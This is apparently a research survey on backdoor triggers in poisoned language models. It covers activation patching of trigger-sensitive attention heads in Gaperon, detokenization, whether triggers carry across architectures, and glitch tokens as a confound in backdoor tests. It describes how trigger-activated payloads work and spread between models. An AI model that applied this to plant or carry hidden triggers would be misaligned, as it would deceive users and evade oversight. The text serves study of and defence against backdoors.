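Some researchers examine models' activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output, because attack success rates don't show whether two models recognize a trigger in the same way. If different models represent a trigger similarly, that could help explain why it works across architectures.

A language model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. A model can recognize a trigger of several tokens only after attention has combined information from those tokens.

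### Which attention heads respond to a trigger

Lasnier and colleagues looked for the heads that respond to the triggers in the Gaperon models, which switch the output from English to French or German about 90% of the time or more. They used activation patching, which tests a component by moving its output from one run of the model into another. For the French trigger, they proceeded as follows:

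1. They ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger and averaged each head's output.
2. They ran it again with a fake trigger, made of other Latin-looking words with the same number of tokens, and recorded the probability of the first token of a French continuation.
3. They repeated the run with the fake trigger but replaced one head's output with its average from the real-trigger runs.
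4. They calculated how much this replacement changed the log probability of the French token.

The result for each head is

Δ = log p(French token, head replaced) − log p(French token, head unchanged).

Suppose replacing one head raises the probability from 0.1% to 1%. Then Δ = ln 0.01 − ln 0.001 ≈ 2.3, so the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one. A head without such information has a Δ near zero.

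The researchers also looked for heads that encode the output language when there is no trigger. They compared a French passage with an English one, each followed by the same French continuation, and patched the heads in the same way. They then compared the ten heads with the highest Δ in each experiment using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of different items in both:

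J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists of ten heads had five in common and contained 15 different heads in total, so J = 5/15 = 0.33. For German, they shared six heads out of 14, so J = 0.43. Across the three model sizes and both languages, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Random lists would have an expected J below 0.01.

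The shared heads also behaved similarly in both experiments. For the head with the greatest overlap in each model, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its average outputs with and without the trigger (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Many of the same heads also encoded Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in Gaperon, so these heads are probably not a by-product of the poisoning.

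### What the overlap says about other models

The overlap suggests that the backdoor produces its payload partly through components the model already uses to choose a language. It is weaker evidence of how the model recognizes the trigger, because both experiments ranked heads by their effect on the probability of a French or German continuation. That ranking favors heads involved in producing the language, whatever caused the switch.

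Four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. They could be specific to the trigger or have ranked just below the top ten for language. The Jaccard index can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't account for how strongly each head affects the output.

Switching off the shared heads gave mixed results. In German, it made the continuation harder to predict after both the trigger and a German passage, as expected if the heads helped produce the continuation in both cases. In French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models had other ways to produce French because Gaperon's training data contained a large amount of it.

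The index of 0.43 also doesn't measure similarity between models, because both lists come from the same model. Other multilingual models probably also have components that control the output language, which would make the French payload easy for many of them to learn. That may be one reason De Muri and colleagues' Mistral student could learn it from a Llama teacher. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful payloads also use existing components or require new ones.

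To find where the models recognize a trigger, the researchers patched the activations at each trigger token, layer by layer. Information about the trigger usually collected at its last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. The exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, where the information first appeared at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12. Models also join the pieces of ordinary words in their early layers.

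### How early layers join the pieces of a word

Language models can combine several vectors into a representation of a word, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes the result of detokenization as an "inner lexicon".

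In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that a model's tokenizer normally keeps as one token. They then took the next-to-last layer's vector at the last piece and measured its cosine similarity to the vector for the unsplit word. The examples are from Llama 2 7B.

| Split | Similarity to the unsplit word |
|---|---|
| fo + lder | 0.94 |
| po + or | 0.91 |
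| fo + od | 0.51 |
| err + or | 0.48 |

"Poor" and "error" end in the same piece, so the model can distinguish them only by using information from the earlier piece. When Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output from a successful split to a failed one with the same ending, the vector moved 53% of the way toward the successful word. For pairs with the same beginning, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two.

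They found the same division of labor in all twelve models they tested, from eight families with various tokenizers and training data. The process took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which makes the distance between tokens easy to compute, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Words split into more pieces needed more layers, but even six-piece words were mostly reassembled by layer 6 of Llama 2's 32 layers.

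Detokenization could make the way a tokenizer splits a trigger less important. If two splits produce nearly the same vector at the last token, the later layers receive nearly the same input and should respond the same way. Models with different tokenizers could also each build a single representation of a phrase from their own tokens.

This would help explain why the models tested in *Broken Tokens?* tolerated unfamiliar splits. With randomly split prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 7B kept 73.1%. Changing the split could therefore weaken a backdoor more in one developer's model than in another's.

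### Where detokenization fails

Some splits cause prediction errors even when the word is common. Llama 2 processed "ad" + "vanced" as "advanced" and predicted continuations such as "technology". But after "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". When splits were ranked by their similarity to the unsplit word, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the unsplit word 24% of the time in the lowest fifth and 78% in the highest.

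A model can also recognize a word and still treat it as misspelled. In *Broken Tokens?*, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 92.0% of the time when asked to repeat words with unusual token splits and correct any typing errors. But when it had to choose between such a word and a real misspelling, it identified the misspelling only 55.8% of the time, close to chance. If the model treats an unusual split as a typing error, a backdoor that works despite misspellings may also work despite a new split, while one that requires exact spelling may fail.

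The version of Llama without chat training recognized the words about as well (90.8%), but it tended to continue unusually split text with garbled words. This is another reason a test before fine-tuning could miss a backdoor.

The main gap in the evidence is strings that no tokenizer keeps whole. Busigin and Pinter needed an unsplit version of each word for comparison, so they excluded rare words, many names and invented strings like "narvok". A model has no existing representation of "narvok" to reconstruct, so the earlier doubt about new splits of a planted string remains.

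Detokenization happens mainly in the first 6% to 30% of the layers, and Gaperon's trigger information forms at a similar depth, in the first 7.5% to 25%. This is consistent with a model assembling a trigger much as it assembles a word, but neither study tested that directly.

### Do different models represent concepts alike?

A semantic trigger depends more on whether each model has a usable representation of the concept than on joining particular subword pieces. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models converge on similar representations as they become more capable, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the claim applies across architectures, training data and objectives, and even between text and image models. Researchers still disagree about what the models are converging toward, according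 to the same paper.

Much of the debate is about how to measure similarity between models. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar pairs of inputs are in one model with how similar the same pairs are in the other. A score of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. Two models can therefore score high because their architectures are similar, even if they haven't learned the same concepts.

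*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, examined this problem by comparing each score with the scores that remained after random shuffling, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. With this correction, CKA largely stopped rising with model size. Larger models still agreed more on each input's nearest neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

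For example, "governor" and "mayor" could be among the three nearest neighbors of "senator" in both models, but much closer to it in one than in the other. If this pattern holds for topics used as triggers, typical examples might fall within the topic in both models, while some borderline examples do in only one.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measures disagree because they test different kinds of alignment, and that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds independently trained models reliably reach. On this account, convergence is a matter of degree and may be enough for one use of a representation but not for another.

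*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that related concepts clustered in three of four models, but true synonyms with different wording did so only in Mistral. According to the paper, this fits better with models learning which words occur together than with a deeper shared understanding of meaning. If so, models trained on very different data mixtures might learn less similar concepts, and a semantic trigger might cover different paraphrases in each.

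*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, not that they converge on reality itself. The weaker claim would be enough for shared semantic triggers, since two models could both learn a backdoor about a politician if each had some way of recognizing references to that person.

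### The same representation with a different link

Even with identical representations, two models could have different backdoors. Suppose two toy models represent Lelle's trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", with the same two features, one active when the text contains "per" and the other when it contains "RFC". Each model produces the payload when its weighted sum of the features reaches 1.

| Input | Features (per, RFC) | Model A, weights (0, 1) | Model B, weights (1, 0) |
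|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | (1, 1) | 1, payload | 1, payload |
| "RFC 9000" | (0, 1) | 1, payload | 0, normal answer |
| "per our agreement" | (1, 0) | 0, normal answer | 1, payload |

Both toy models represent every input the same way, and training on the exact trigger succeeded in both, but they learned different backdoors. Lelle saw much the same difference between Qwen and Llama. Similarity measures such as CKA would not detect the difference in the toy models, because these measures compare features and not the weights that lead to the payload.

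Two models could store their features in different directions and still respond to exactly the same inputs, since each learns weights that suit its own representation. The subliminal learning experiments with number sequences also showed that similar concepts are not always enough to pass a behavior from one model to another.

### Strings that disturb only some vocabularies

Glitch tokens show that a string can make one model behave strangely and leave another unaffected because their vocabularies differ. In *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found that GPT-3 could not repeat certain strings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", apparently an internet username, it answered "distribute". The string had its own token, but it was very rare or absent in the training data, so the model had hardly learned how to handle it.

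Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched many models for such under-trained tokens. For each model, they selected the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and tested those tokens with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to produce any normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

The token " ForCanBeConverted" turned up in models from Alibaba, Meta and Stability AI, which had all built on the same OpenAI vocabulary. Some long tokens from Claude 2's tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. One of Mistral's commercial models could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which supported the suspicion that Mistral had developed it from Llama 2.

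More recent models have the same problem. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat a Cyrillic string, and it replied with a Malayalam word meaning "people". Finke identified the string by examining GPT-oss, an open OpenAI model that shares GPT-5's vocabulary.

But two models that share a vocabulary can have different glitch tokens. The table gives Land and Bartolo's results for models that use one of two older vocabularies.

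| Vocabulary | Model | Under-trained tokens, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 178 of 993 |

The vocabulary determines which strings have their own tokens, and the training data largely determine which of those tokens a model learns properly. GPT-NeoX and Pythia had few under-trained tokens, probably because their developers built the vocabulary from the same dataset they used to train the models. Model size matters too. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found only 33.56% similarity between the glitch tokens of different Llama 2 models, although they share a tokenizer and training data.

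The clearest evidence that tokenization causes these failures comes from changing how the text is split into tokens while leaving the model unchanged. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaced glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text. Across ten models with six kinds of tokenizer, this repaired an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens. For example, one model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described it as an icon library when the string was split differently.

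Not every alternative split repairs a token. Tang and colleagues tested several candidates for each token and chose the best. In three of the models, undoing the last merge repaired only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens. They also counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this broad definition, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary consists of glitch tokens, compared with the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically found to be severely under-trained. Many of the repaired tokens may therefore have been ones the model recognized but could not spell or count the characters in.

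Glitch tokens are an imperfect guide to backdoors because they cause errors when a model has had too little training on them, and poisoned documents would provide some of that training. A string that causes errors in a clean model might therefore still become a working trigger. When the payload is gibberish, researchers also have to test an unpoisoned model with the same vocabulary, or they could mistake a glitch token's garbled output for a backdoor.
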